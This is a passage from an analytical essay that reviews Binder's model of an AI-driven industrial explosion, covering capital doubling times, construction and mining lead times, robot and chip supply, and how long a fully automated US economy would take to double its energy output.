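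Together these costs reduce the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56 at today's hours. In the fast-growing economy, making robots accounts for 1.4% of output and running data centres for 0.5%.

The $30,000 price is the assumption most open to doubt today. Binder says humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he expects mass production to lower the price because robots use materials and parts similar to those in cars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses about $100,000, as does Forethought's calculation. This higher price only slightly slows the growth of the whole economy. If both robots and computing cost 3.3 times the central figures, interpolating between Binder's results gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years at today's hours instead of 1.2. Raising the price of robots alone would have a smaller effect.

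The more demanding tenfold test assumes $300,000 robots and ten times as much computing per worker. At today's hours, growth falls to 0.33 and the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in costs "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but in his table it falls by about 40%. The doubling time is still far shorter than today's, but it is about a year only if plants run without stopping.

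Computing needs could exceed even the tenfold case, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In Binder's results, each additional multiple of the central costs adds about five weeks to the doubling time. Extending that pattern to a hundredfold increase gives a doubling time of around 11 years, though this is a long extrapolation.

But at a hundred times the central estimate, computing alone would cost $110,000 a year for each worker it replaced, so companies would keep the worker, who costs $70,000. A machine that expensive wouldn't meet Binder's definition of AGI, which requires a competitive cost. High computing costs are therefore more likely to delay full automation than to produce a fully automated economy that grows slowly.

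### The adjusted rates and the economy behind them

Binder then lowers the rates to allow for poorer ores, costlier energy and the delay before new capital starts working. At emergency utilisation, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. At 168 hours a week, it falls from 1.26 to 0.95, a doubling time of about nine months. These two figures are his headline range. With the same adjustments, growth at today's hours is 0.45, a doubling time of 1.5 years, so the claim that capital could double in "about a year" depends on plants running much longer hours than they do now.

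All these rates assume that owners reinvest everything and that the mix of industries is very different from today's. Any consumption would lower the rates. The table shows shares of output before the adjustments.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
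| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six industries produce a tenth of American output now and would produce more than three-fifths. Machinery's share would rise about 16-fold. Binder warns against taking the percentages literally, because they use current prices and prices would change greatly. Even so, the present economy is far from these proportions, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds the shift would take a few years.

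Binder calls the result both a maximum and "a conservative lower bound". It is the fastest steady growth that 2017 methods allow, so anyone who expects AI to improve those methods would consider it a low estimate of the maximum. Actual growth could still be slower. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He is right, and the same limit applies to any calculation of this kind, because the tables measure what industries need in order to grow, while owners, voters and governments would still decide how much to build.

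### The same calculation for other countries

*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 data and 45 broad industries. If the American figures were unusual, these results should be very different.

| Country | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 years |
| Italy | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
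| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 years |

The average for 16 countries is 0.54, the same as the American figure. Binder excludes the other two, Ireland (1.14) and the United Kingdom (0.92), because their data are unreliable. Multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earn elsewhere, which makes Irish capital look far more productive than it is. Excluding the two countries is reasonable, and it lowers the average, so it doesn't favor his argument.

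The agreement between countries is good evidence that the result isn't peculiar to American accounts. It doesn't rule out errors in the method, since every country's figure comes from the same assumptions. Germany has the slowest growth in the sample, even though it is known for building machines. Its doubling time of 1.8 years with free labour would rise above two years once the model included delays, unless German plants also worked longer hours.

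The American rate is 0.54 here and 0.61 in the detailed model. Binder attributes the gap to the broader industry groups, which average together products that need a lot of capital and products that need little. That may be part of the reason, but the two calculations also use different data on capital and divide it among types of goods differently.

China isn't among the 18 countries, though it manufactures more than any of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* suggests that developing countries might have faster rates because their factories use more labour and less equipment, but Binder couldn't find detailed enough tables to check. Evidence from solar manufacturing also suggests faster rates in China, where polysilicon and wafer factories are much cheaper to build than elsewhere. The missing data therefore probably make Binder's estimate of the fastest possible growth too low, but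 evidence from one heavily subsidised industry isn't enough to tell by how much.

### Weak points in the tables

The tables record dollars, whereas growth depends on tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, but this affects the growth estimate less than one might expect. If energy in the two-industry example became twice as expensive, a unit of machines would use twice as many dollars of energy. But each dollar's worth of energy would need half as much capital to produce, so g would still be 0.60.

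The method is inaccurate when buyers pay different prices for the same thing. An aluminium smelter usually pays less for a kilowatt-hour than a household does, so each dollar it spends on electricity requires more power plant capacity than the average dollar spent on electricity. A fast-growing economy would consist largely of heavy electricity users like smelters. The tables may therefore understate how many power plants it would need and overstate how fast it could grow.

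Old equipment may cause a larger error in the same direction. The model measures capital by its value after depreciation, which amounts to assuming that a machine that has lost half its value does half the work of a new one. If the machine actually works as well as ever, producing the same output takes more machinery than the accounts imply. An economy that doubled every year would have to buy almost all its machines new, at full price. Those machines would also need less replacement than the model allows for, which offsets part of the error.

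The capital data also cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 detailed industries gets its group's ratio of capital to output. A maker of precision gears, for example, counts as needing the same capital per dollar of output as other machinery makers.

This would slow growth only slightly if the gear maker merely needed more capital, because the economy could invest more in gear factories. Suppose gears make up 1% of the value of machines in the two-industry example, and gear factories need ten times as much capital as other machine factories. The total capital behind each unit of machines rises from 1.67 to 1.76, and g falls from 0.60 to 0.57.

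It would do much more harm if gear makers depended on rare skills, a scarce mineral or tools that only one company makes, and so couldn't expand quickly at any price. The equation rules this out by assuming that doubling every input doubles output. A table that combines gears with pumps and bulldozers can't show whether this is true for gears.

The age of the data is a minor concern. Binder used the 2017 tables because detailed ones take years to compile. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he finds that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with equipment. At that pace of decline, using 2026 data would lower the rate by roughly a tenth.

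A 2017 table also contains no humanoid robot industry. Binder constructs one from 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment, and assumes that its factories need the same capital as car factories. That is a sensible guess for an industry that hardly exists, and because robots are such a small share of output, even a fairly large error wouldn't change the answer much.

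Binder also gives each industry one fixed recipe, while von Neumann's theory lets an economy choose between methods of production. Companies chose today's recipes when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought durable, labour-saving machines. With cheap robots and very high interest rates, many companies would do better with simpler equipment and more labour. Part 3 argues that fixed recipes understate growth for this reason, and also because they describe the average plant rather than the best one.

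Using fixed recipes can also make the estimated growth rate too high. It means assuming that robots can take over every job in an existing plant without rebuilding it, and without stoppages that human workers would have prevented. The first automated plants will probably fall short of that, but later ones might do better than the 2017 recipes because their designers wouldn't have to leave room for people.

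## How much do construction lead times slow growth?

Construction delays add about two months to each of Binder's headline doubling times, which is surprisingly little given that factories usually take a year or two to build. One reason is that companies can start new plants before they finish the last ones, so the doubling time can be shorter than the lead time (the whole wait from the decision to build something until it produces). Another is that Binder's detailed version leaves out permits and order queues, which account for much of the wait today.

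### The lag equation

Suppose that each unit of working capital produces μ units of new capital a year, that owners reinvest everything, and that nothing wears out. New capital starts work τ years after builders commit the resources, a delay that modellers call the construction lag. The capital that enters service today then comes from the output of τ years ago:

dK/dt = μK(t − τ).

If capital grows at a steady rate g, the stock τ years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). Dividing both sides by K gives

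g = μe^(−gτ).

Since g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. With μ = 0.8 and a two-year lag, g is about 0.38. At that rate, the stock two years ago was 47% of today's, and 0.8 × 0.47 is 0.38.

| Lag | Growth rate per year (μ = 0.8) | Doubling time | Doubling time with twice the productivity (μ = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.87 years | 0.43 years |
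| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.71 years |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 3.4 years |

With a two-year construction lag, capital would double in less time than it takes to finish a plant, so plants under construction would outnumber working ones by about 12%. With a ten-year lag, there would be four times as much capital under construction as in use.

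If the lag is much shorter than the doubling time, growth is close to μ, and a one-month lag lengthens the doubling time by only three weeks. For long lags, the equation is easier to interpret as g = ln(μ/g)/τ. Productivity appears only inside the logarithm, so raising it has little effect. With a ten-year lag, making capital ten times as productive cuts the doubling time only from 4.3 years to 2.2. Better machines would therefore speed up growth much less in an economy where construction is slow than in one where it is fast.

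Economists call such delays "time to build". Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, proved that an economy of this kind has a single path of steady growth and oscillates as it approaches it. The equation describes only that path, so it can't show how much growth would fluctuate in the first few years.

A delay before a machine starts work slows growth far more than an early end to its working life. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) models machines that start work at once but stop after T years. The fastest possible growth rate, g, then solves g = A(1 − e^(−gT)). If A is 0.8 and machines last ten years, g is 0.7997, almost the same as if they lasted forever. By the time a machine retires, the economy is about 3,000 times larger than when it started work, so losing it barely affects growth. A ten-year delay before machines start work,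 however, reduces g to 0.16.

Erdil and Besiroglu assume a milder form of delay, in which some investment becomes useful immediately and progressively less does so at longer waits. They conclude that delays of a few years cause "only a minor reduction" in growth. That seems to understate the effect. With this kind of delay the growth rate is g = μ/(1 + gτ), where μ is the growth rate without delays and τ is the average wait. An average wait of three years reduces a continuous growth rate of 0.30 to 0.19. In yearly terms, growth falls from 35% to 21%, which takes it below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

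### The lags in Binder's model

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to its 400 industries. Work on each capital good has to start τ years before anyone can use it, when the economy is smaller, so the model multiplies the capital that industries need by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate. Faster growth increases this multiplier, but needing more capital slows growth, so the model repeats the calculation until the growth rate stops changing.

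Today's accounts already include some of this cost, because investors expect a return on the money they tie up during construction. At a 5% cost of capital, a two-year lag makes a factory about 10% more expensive. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same lag makes it almost five times as expensive.

The headline estimate uses an average lag of one month for equipment, to cover transport, installation and testing, and six months for structures. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Binder reports that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Denain and Rivière give eight months for the same plant, counting from groundbreaking to trial production. The longer figure is the better guide because the lag lasts until production starts.

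Binder takes the effective lag to be about half the construction time, because builders spread their spending over the project. If a factory takes a year to build, the foundations go unused for a year, but the last machines are put to use almost immediately. His six-month lag for structures therefore corresponds to a one-year build. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months, for a lag of two to three months, so the headline figure is more cautious than his own expectation.

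The halving rule is accurate enough at these speeds. If spending is spread evenly over a build time B, the growth rate is exactly g = ln(1 + μB)/B. With μ = 0.8 and a two-year build, this formula gives a doubling time of 1.45 years, while the halving rule gives 1.41 years. If the whole cost were paid at the start, the doubling time would be 1.8 years.

The next table shows how Binder's results depend on the two lags. It gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets, at emergency utilisation and before the adjustments for costlier materials and energy.

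| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.68 (1.0) | 0.60 (1.2) | 0.49 (1.4) |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 (0.9 years) | 0.66 (1.1) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.48 (1.4) |
| 6 months | 0.64 (1.1 years) | 0.58 (1.2) | 0.54 (1.3) | 0.46 (1.5) |

Even if structures have a two-year lag, which under the halving rule means they take four years to build, the economy doubles in about a year and a half. This is because structures make up only about half the capital in the fastest-growing economy, and the rest arrives much sooner. Lengthening the equipment lag from zero to six months slows growth about as much as the same change for structures.

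Once the model includes costlier materials and energy, the headline lags reduce growth from 0.70 to 0.59 (a 16% loss) at emergency utilisation, and from 1.20 to 0.95 (21%) if plants never stop. The proportional loss is larger in the faster-growing economy, as the equation predicts.

Both lags end when a plant opens, but new plants can take years to reach full output. The IEA found that most battery factories need more than five years to approach their nominal output, which suggests that the real delay is longer for complex products. But a plant running at half its planned output is much better than an unfinished one, so counting all five years as a lag would overstate the delay.

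### Queues and permits

In Part 3 of his series, Binder replaces the two lags with separate estimates for each industry. He adds commissioning time in 19 industries, including metals, chemicals and chipmaking, as well as time for transport and production. Growth is 0.68 a year, only slightly different from the 0.63 in the two-lag version he compares it with.

Binder's definition of a lag matters much more. Part 3 removes all regulatory and administrative time, and assumes that AI and robots could match the fastest construction anyone has demonstrated. It also excludes the time an order waits before production starts. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years because the factory has other orders to fill first. Ships and aircraft take about a year to build and also have backlogs of several years. Binder leaves out similar queues for gas and steam turbines.

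Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that is already growing steadily. Queues form when orders grow faster than capacity, and in steady growth transformer factories double as often as the industries that buy from them. But leaving out queues is a poor assumption for the start of an industrial explosion, when every industry would place large orders with suppliers built for slow growth. Queues would lengthen at first and shorten only later.

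Permits are harder to dismiss, because companies would have to apply for them far in advance. Waiting for a permit ties up little capital, since the applicant can hold off on buying steel until it arrives. But if capital doubles every year and a permit takes five years, companies have to apply now for enough plant to support an economy 32 times as large. Regulators who now consider one power station would have to consider dozens, for customers that don't exist yet. If they refused, growth would slow, however fast robots could build.

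Binder's most important decision about lags is therefore to exclude permits. That decision depends on a prediction about politics, unlike the six months for structures, which is a prediction about engineering. AI could prepare an environmental study much faster, but much of the delay comes from people who oppose the project. If builders had to commit all their resources five years ahead, the simple equation with μ = 0.8 would give a doubling time of 2.9 years. Five years of paperwork before anyone commits resources would slow growth much less, provided that applications could start early enough.

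### The dispute over mines

Mines have some of the longest lead times of any industry. In an online discussion, a critic of Forethought's analysis argued that these lead times make its estimated doubling times irrelevant, because robot factories would run short of materials long before new mines opened, and metal prices would soar. By the critic's figures, a new mine takes over a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production.

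Tom Davidson, a co-author of the analysis, replied that the economy can double in less than three years even if a mine takes three years to build. Robots could double in number every year while total mining capacity grows eightfold every three years. Builders would have to put a larger share of robot labour into mines, but he thought this was manageable because mines cost much less than other manufacturing capital. He also asked how much of the delay was due to bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go if crews worked day and night and spent ten times as much.

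Data from S&P Global, a financial data company, broadly support the critic's timeline. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, finds that 203 operating mines took an average of 14 years to go from discovery to production. Another 29 mines have completed feasibility studies but not opened, and they are expected to take nearly 30 years on average. The average for both groups combined is 16 years.

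The claim that lead times have grown fivefold since the 1990s is less reliable. The sample includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so a mine that opened in the 1990s could not have taken more than ten years. The claim also compares mines that have opened with projects that have not, which naturally include the slowest. Manalo (2024) includes older discoveries and finds a smaller but still considerable rise, from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–23.

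Construction takes up little of this time. Crux Investor, an investment website, divides S&P's earlier 16.3-year average into 12.3 years for discovery, exploration and studies, 1.7 years between the feasibility study and construction, and 2.3 years from the start of construction to first production. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) attributes the longer lead times to exploration, permitting and financing.

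Faster construction would not be enough, because disputes and financing problems also delay projects. The Resolution copper mine in Arizona might open in the mid-2030s, around 40 years after its discovery. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and federal agencies have paused or rescinded its permits. Robots could dig there much faster, even though the ore is a kilometre down, but they would not settle the dispute over whether to mine the site. In Ecuador, the government revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence four months after granting it, following protests about a nearby water source. Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine took 32 years, partly because its owners struggled to raise money.

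Davidson's arithmetic is right for an economy in steady growth if mines are a small part of capital and the lag is moderate. The table assumes that, without delays, all capital would double in exactly one year. It shows what happens if one part of that capital has a long lag and builders pay that part's whole cost at the start.

| Part of capital with the lag | 1-year lag | 3-year lag | 10-year lag | 16-year lag |
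|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |

Binder puts mining at about 1% of output. Its share of capital could be larger, but if it were 2%, a three-year lag would lengthen the doubling time by only about a month. A 16-year lag would make the doubling time two and a half times as long, so a small industry can slow the whole economy's growth if its builders have to pay early enough. Exploration and studies take up most of a mine's lead time, but most of the money is spent later, on construction, so the actual effect on growth is much closer to the three-year column.

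The calculation also accounts for high interest rates, which the critic raised as a separate objection. In an economy that doubles every year, money put into a mine three years before it opens has to earn back eight times as much. Metal would become more expensive, but it is a small part of the cost of most products. Davidson accepts that high interest rates raise the cost of capital and suggests companies would respond by building things that don't last as long.

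A lead time of 16 years would still be impossible to sustain, because if the economy doubled every year, explorers would now have to be looking for deposits to supply an economy 65,000 times the size of today's. Mining companies could put off the problem for a few doublings by developing deposits they already know about. After that, they would have to explore much faster, or the economy would have to grow more slowly.

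Davidson's reply is weakest for the first cycle. If companies start building mines on the day robots arrive, those mines will produce no ore for three years. Until then, everyone must share the output of existing mines. American mines already run at about 85% of capacity, according to the Federal Reserve, so they could produce perhaps 18% more without expanding. Robot makers could outbid other users for metal and recycle scrap, which could support several doublings of robot production while the industry is small, but not three doublings of all physical capital.

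To have eight times as many mines after three years, builders would have to start seven times the existing stock at once. If mines are 2% of the world's capital, the new ones would equal 14% of it. An economy that could double in a year would need only about a fifth of a year's output to build them, but the makers of drills and haul trucks would first have to expand, because they now supply an industry that is barely growing. Manalo's sample has only one project past its feasibility study for every seven operating mines. Some of those projects are very large, but if that ratio is typical, building all of them would fall far short of an eightfold increase.

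### Chip factories and power grids

The same distinction between steady growth and the first cycle applies to chip factories, or fabs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that chip production probably has the longest time lag of the ways AI could speed up its own development. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, AI could plan fabs ten times faster and do their engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster, but strong physical and operational constraints would remain. Binder's Part 3 assumes that an advanced chip takes 90 days to pass through a fab, and that AI could cut this to 30 days.

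Chips should pass the test for steady growth if they remain a small share of capital. Binder made essentially this argument when a reader suggested that cutting-edge chips could be the main bottleneck, and added that a larger industry can compensate for longer lead times. The reader replied that this depends on whether extra spending can expand such a complex industry quickly. This matters because the lag equation assumes that builders can start as many fabs as they can pay for. If only a few suppliers can make the necessary tools, the number of fabs under construction can't increase until those suppliers expand.

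In the first cycle, the delays would add up because toolmakers would have to expand their plants and build the tools before a new fab could install them, and the fab would then need time to reduce its defects. Unlike ore, chips are not used up, so owners could move existing data centres from other work to running robots while they waited. A shortage of new chips would therefore slow the growth of the automated workforce without stopping the machines already in use.

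Power grids are a more serious problem because they make up a much larger share of capital. If power plants and lines were a fifth of all capital and had a three-year lag, the doubling time in the table above would rise from a year to 1.6 years, even in steady growth. The effect would be smaller if builders spread their spending over the three years, but spending a little more on power would not make the delay unimportant.

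The first doubling would also take longer for grids than for robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Waits for transformers and grid connections could make the first doubling even slower. Some factories might avoid the wait for a connection by building power plants on site, but they would still need transformers and generators, and at first they would order them from the same few manufacturers as everyone else.

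## How long would the first doubling take from today's economy?

A fully automated United States would need about four years to double its energy production and about two more to double it again, according to Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs it. The maximum growth rate, which would double output about once a year, applies only to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and businesses such as restaurants can't switch to making machine tools.

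Suppose the existing economy kept producing what it does now while an automated economy of the same size grew up beside it, with the mix of industries that Binder calculates would grow fastest. Total output would double, but machinery output would rise about 17-fold, primary metals 12-fold and construction fivefold. A 17-fold rise is about four doublings, so machine makers would have to double their output about once a year for four years before the whole economy doubled once.

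### A simple model

Part 2 starts with investors who divert part of the economy's output to build a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If K is the sector's capital and Y is today's GDP, then

dK/dt = gK + fY.

Here g is the maximum growth rate and f is the fraction of GDP that investors divert. Starting from nothing, the sector has capital of (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. The economy counts as doubled when this reaches vY, where v is today's ratio of capital to GDP. The first doubling therefore takes

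T = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/f).

The table takes v as 3.

| Growth rate of the automated sector | 13% of GDP diverted | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 6.9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 0.6 a year | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | 12 years |
| 1.0 a year | 3.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.0 years |

The middle row is close to Binder's own results of about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%. He considers 13% a rough upper limit, since that is the share of GDP that Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing.

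Cutting investment from 13% of GDP to 0.1%, a 130-fold reduction, less than triples the time to the first doubling. A sector that starts half as large is one doubling behind, so each halving of f adds roughly one of the sector's own doubling times. Halving g from 0.6 to 0.3 slows every doubling, which lengthens the wait by 50% to 80%.

The formula gives the time for capital to double, and output would double sooner. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its net output must produce 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital, compared with about 33 cents in today's economy. If 13% of GDP were diverted to this sector, its output would match today's GDP after 3.6 years. But diverting that much would also delay the doubling, because it would leave almost nothing to replace worn-out capital in the rest of the economy. If 5% of capital wears out each year, the rest of the economy would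 lose a fifth of its capital in four and a half years.

A bigger problem is the model's assumption that any diverted dollar can buy whatever the automated sector needs. Much of that 13% now pays for houses, and homebuilders can't supply turbines.

### A planner with 71 industries

The more detailed model divides the economy into 71 industries, because the 398 used for the maximum growth rate would make it too slow to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capital it gets. No industry can produce more than its existing capital allows. New capital must come from the output left after industries have used materials, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. The planner keeps consumption at today's level so that living standards don't fall, and also keeps net exports fixed.

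The planner tries to build the largest possible economy in the fastest-growing proportions. According to the turnpike theorem, a planner with a different goal would follow almost the same path over a long enough period. A driver on a long trip does best to take the motorway, even if it is off the direct route, and leave it near the destination. Similarly, a planner who ultimately wants shoes should first build up machinery, metals and power, then switch to shoe factories near the end. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a market economy would follow this path, and a planner who wanted the shoes within two years might never come close to the fastest-growing proportions.

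The table shows how long energy production takes to grow in Binder's three main cases, all without construction lags.

| Energy production | Free labour, today's hours | Central robot and computing costs, today's hours | Central costs, emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |
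| Doubling time at the maximum rate | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |

Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because the United States now makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities take longest, because they are already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of capital.

By the third doubling, growth is close to the maximum rate. At today's hours, an economy that grew at the maximum rate from the first day would produce eight times as much energy after 3.9 years, compared with 7.7 years in the model. The wrong starting mix therefore adds nearly four years, or about two at emergency utilisation.

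The answer also depends on using energy as the measure. At emergency utilisation, investment passes 60% of output by the second year, leaving less than 40% for consumption. Since consumption stays at roughly four-fifths of today's output, total output at today's prices must have about doubled by then, a few months before energy production does.

The Soviet Union provides a precedent for the first doubling at today's hours. Its planners also put heavy industry first, and its fuel and electricity output doubled every 4.2 years between 1928 and 1937. They were expanding a much smaller industry, but the comparison makes a four-year doubling easier to believe. There is no such precedent for the second doubling, in about two years, or for machinery output doubling every year for four years. Soviet civilian machinery output took 2.6 years to double.

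### Construction lags and consumption

Construction lags slow the first doubling much more than later ones. At emergency utilisation, lags averaging 0.3–0.5 years, like those in Binder's headline estimate, lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four.

The next table shows the time until energy production doubles at emergency utilisation, with the time until it quadruples in brackets. It accounts for both lags and limits on the share of GDP that goes into investment, including the replacement of worn-out capital.

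| Limit on investment | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever today's consumption leaves | 2.4 years (3.8) | 4.1 years (6.0) | 5.6 years (7.8) |
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 years (4.5) | 4.3 years (6.6) | 5.8 years (8.4) |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 years (6.6) | 5.3 years (8.5) | 6.7 years (over 10) |

In the first row, a half-year lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, more than three times the length of the lag. Once the economy has the right mix, similar lags add only about two months to each doubling. Lags probably add more to the first doubling because it takes several rounds of construction, one after another, each with its own delay. Builders need more machine factories before they can equip enough steel mills and power plants.

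Binder finds that the doubling time rises almost linearly with the lag. Extending that line to a two-year lag gives a first doubling time of nearly nine years. He expects shorter lags, but acknowledges that the first ones may be longer than in a mature automated economy, while builders are still learning automated construction.

Raising investment above about 70% of GDP doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand fast enough to use the money. Below that level, investment matters more. If 80% of GDP goes to consumption, the first doubling takes just under six years even without lags.

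Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. That requires a large change in behaviour. American private investment is now about 18% of GDP, and even China invested only 46% at its recent peak. The 4.3-year result, which has a 50% limit on investment, assumes that Americans would invest a larger share than the Chinese did and that plants would run day and night. Binder suggests that a military race might produce that much investment. Attractive new consumer goods would reduce investment, and a fear of catastrophe might too, by making people less willing to wait for future gains.

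Fast growth would delay higher living standards only briefly. In one version of the model, without lags, consumption starts growing after a year and energy production still doubles in about 3.2 years. The wait is necessary because several industries now send all their spare output to consumers and couldn't all expand at once. A country that invested 60–80% of its output would also consume more within a few years than one that invested much less, because its economy would be so much larger.

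### Why scrapping old capital hardly helps

The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, many of them in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of, such as retail and healthcare. The planner could demolish these assets and reuse the parts. Binder tests this by assuming that a demolished building or machine supplies some fraction of the materials and components for a new one. Even if that fraction is unrealistically high, scrapping saves a few months at most.

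Recovering materials from existing capital makes almost no difference to the first doubling time. Most of that capital is in use, and closing hospitals to recover their steel would lower living standards, which violates a constraint of the model. Much of the surplus capital is housing, which contains little that a machine factory needs. Postponing purchases of durable consumer goods also makes almost no difference, because Binder puts them at less than 2% of consumption.

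The wartime conversion of American car plants is a limited precedent, because those plants suited the new work and the government wanted finished weapons. An industrial explosion would need more power plants and steel mills, which a converted car factory can't replace.

### How many robots would it take?

At emergency utilisation, the model has more than 20 million robots around year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. If each robot replaces about four full-time workers, as Binder assumes, 20 million would do the work of about 80 million people.

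Binder checks these numbers against Denain and Rivière's supply-side estimates, citing a range of 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030, and calls the two broadly comparable. For a population of 20 million robots to double every year, factories must make about 14 million a year. If factories met Denain and Rivière's estimates three years after a surge in demand and then doubled their output in the fourth year, production would reach 10–20 million a year in the case Denain and Rivière call plausible, but only 3–6 million in the case they call clearly achievable. Binder's model is therefore consistent with the plausible case but too fast for the clearly achievable one. Extrapolating recent production trends gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider that much more speculative.

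Magnets are another constraint, which a breakdown into 71 broad industries is too coarse to show. Robot motors use rare-earth magnets, and Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* estimates that 10 million humanoids would need about 12% of the existing supply of heavy rare earths. At that rate, robot production in the model's fourth year would need about 17%, which robot makers could probably buy from other users. Making about 80 million robots a year would use the whole supply, and the model passes that level before year eight. By then, mines would have to produce much more, or engineers would have to design motors that need less.

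A shortage of robots would slow growth less than a shortage of power in the first few years, because people could do some of the robots' work. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over would be available, though training them would take time.

### Where the model is too fast or too slow

The planner knows every industry's needs years in advance, whereas real investors would have to guess. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first and bring idle factories back into use. High prices would steer investment into many of the industries the planner would choose. But investors often overreact to high prices, as polysilicon makers did, and similar mistakes across the economy would tie up machines that other industries needed.

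Broad categories also hide shortages. The model limits total machinery output but treats all machinery as one product, so it can't represent a shortage of turbines when bulldozers are plentiful. Replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as djbinder, Binder said his transition results made him sceptical that chips would be a bottleneck, but acknowledged that the model might hide such a bottleneck within a larger sector.

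The model also assumes that a mature automated economy exists on the first day. This matters most for the 2.4-year result, because running plants day and night takes extra labour and the robot population starts near zero. Companies would first need time to adopt the technology, and the model doesn't count that time. Binder calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable when predicting the date of the first doubling, but a three-year delay would increase the time from AGI's arrival to that doubling from four years to seven.

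On the other hand, companies will probably have automated a good deal before machines can do every job, which would give the transition a head start. In the simple model, with g at 0.6 and 13% of GDP diverted, capital takes 4.5 years to double if the automated sector starts from nothing, but three years if it starts with a tenth as much capital as the whole economy has today. The tenfold gain that Forethought expects from AI-directed workers would be a much larger head start, if it could happen without new machines.

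The American starting point may also be unusually poor. A country that already invests heavily and makes a lot of machinery, as China does, would have less to rearrange and could probably double sooner. The United States could also buy machines from such countries, although the model rules this out by holding net exports fixed. Imports could shorten the American transition considerably but would shorten the world's by less, because the exporting countries would have fewer machines left for their own expansion.

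## Which sector would hold the others back?

Robots, chips, energy and minerals would all have to grow together in an automated economy. Electricity is the sector most likely to hold the others back if the economy gives up fossil fuels. Chips cost relatively little, but they could hold growth back sooner because so few companies can make them or the tools needed to make them. Minerals are the least likely to limit growth, at least for the first few doublings.

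### Expensive inputs and irreplaceable ones

A sector that needs a lot of capital raises the average cost of expanding everything, by an amount that depends on the sector's size. A sector that can't expand quickly at any price slows growth far more if nothing can replace its output. If gear makers could grow by only 10% a year, machine makers could use up stocks of gears and outbid other buyers for a while, but eventually machine output would also grow by only 10% a year, however small the gear sector was.

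Binder's input-output model can't reveal such a cap, but it can measure how much a sector with a long payback time slows growth. He calculates a payback time for each sector, and unlike the payback times discussed earlier, it counts only the sector's own product. For power plants, it is the time they need to generate as much electricity as builders and their suppliers used to make them. An economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the longest payback time among the sectors it depends on.

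| Sector | Payback time with today's energy mix | Payback time with all-solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Electric power | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Computing | 0.03 years | 0.03 years |
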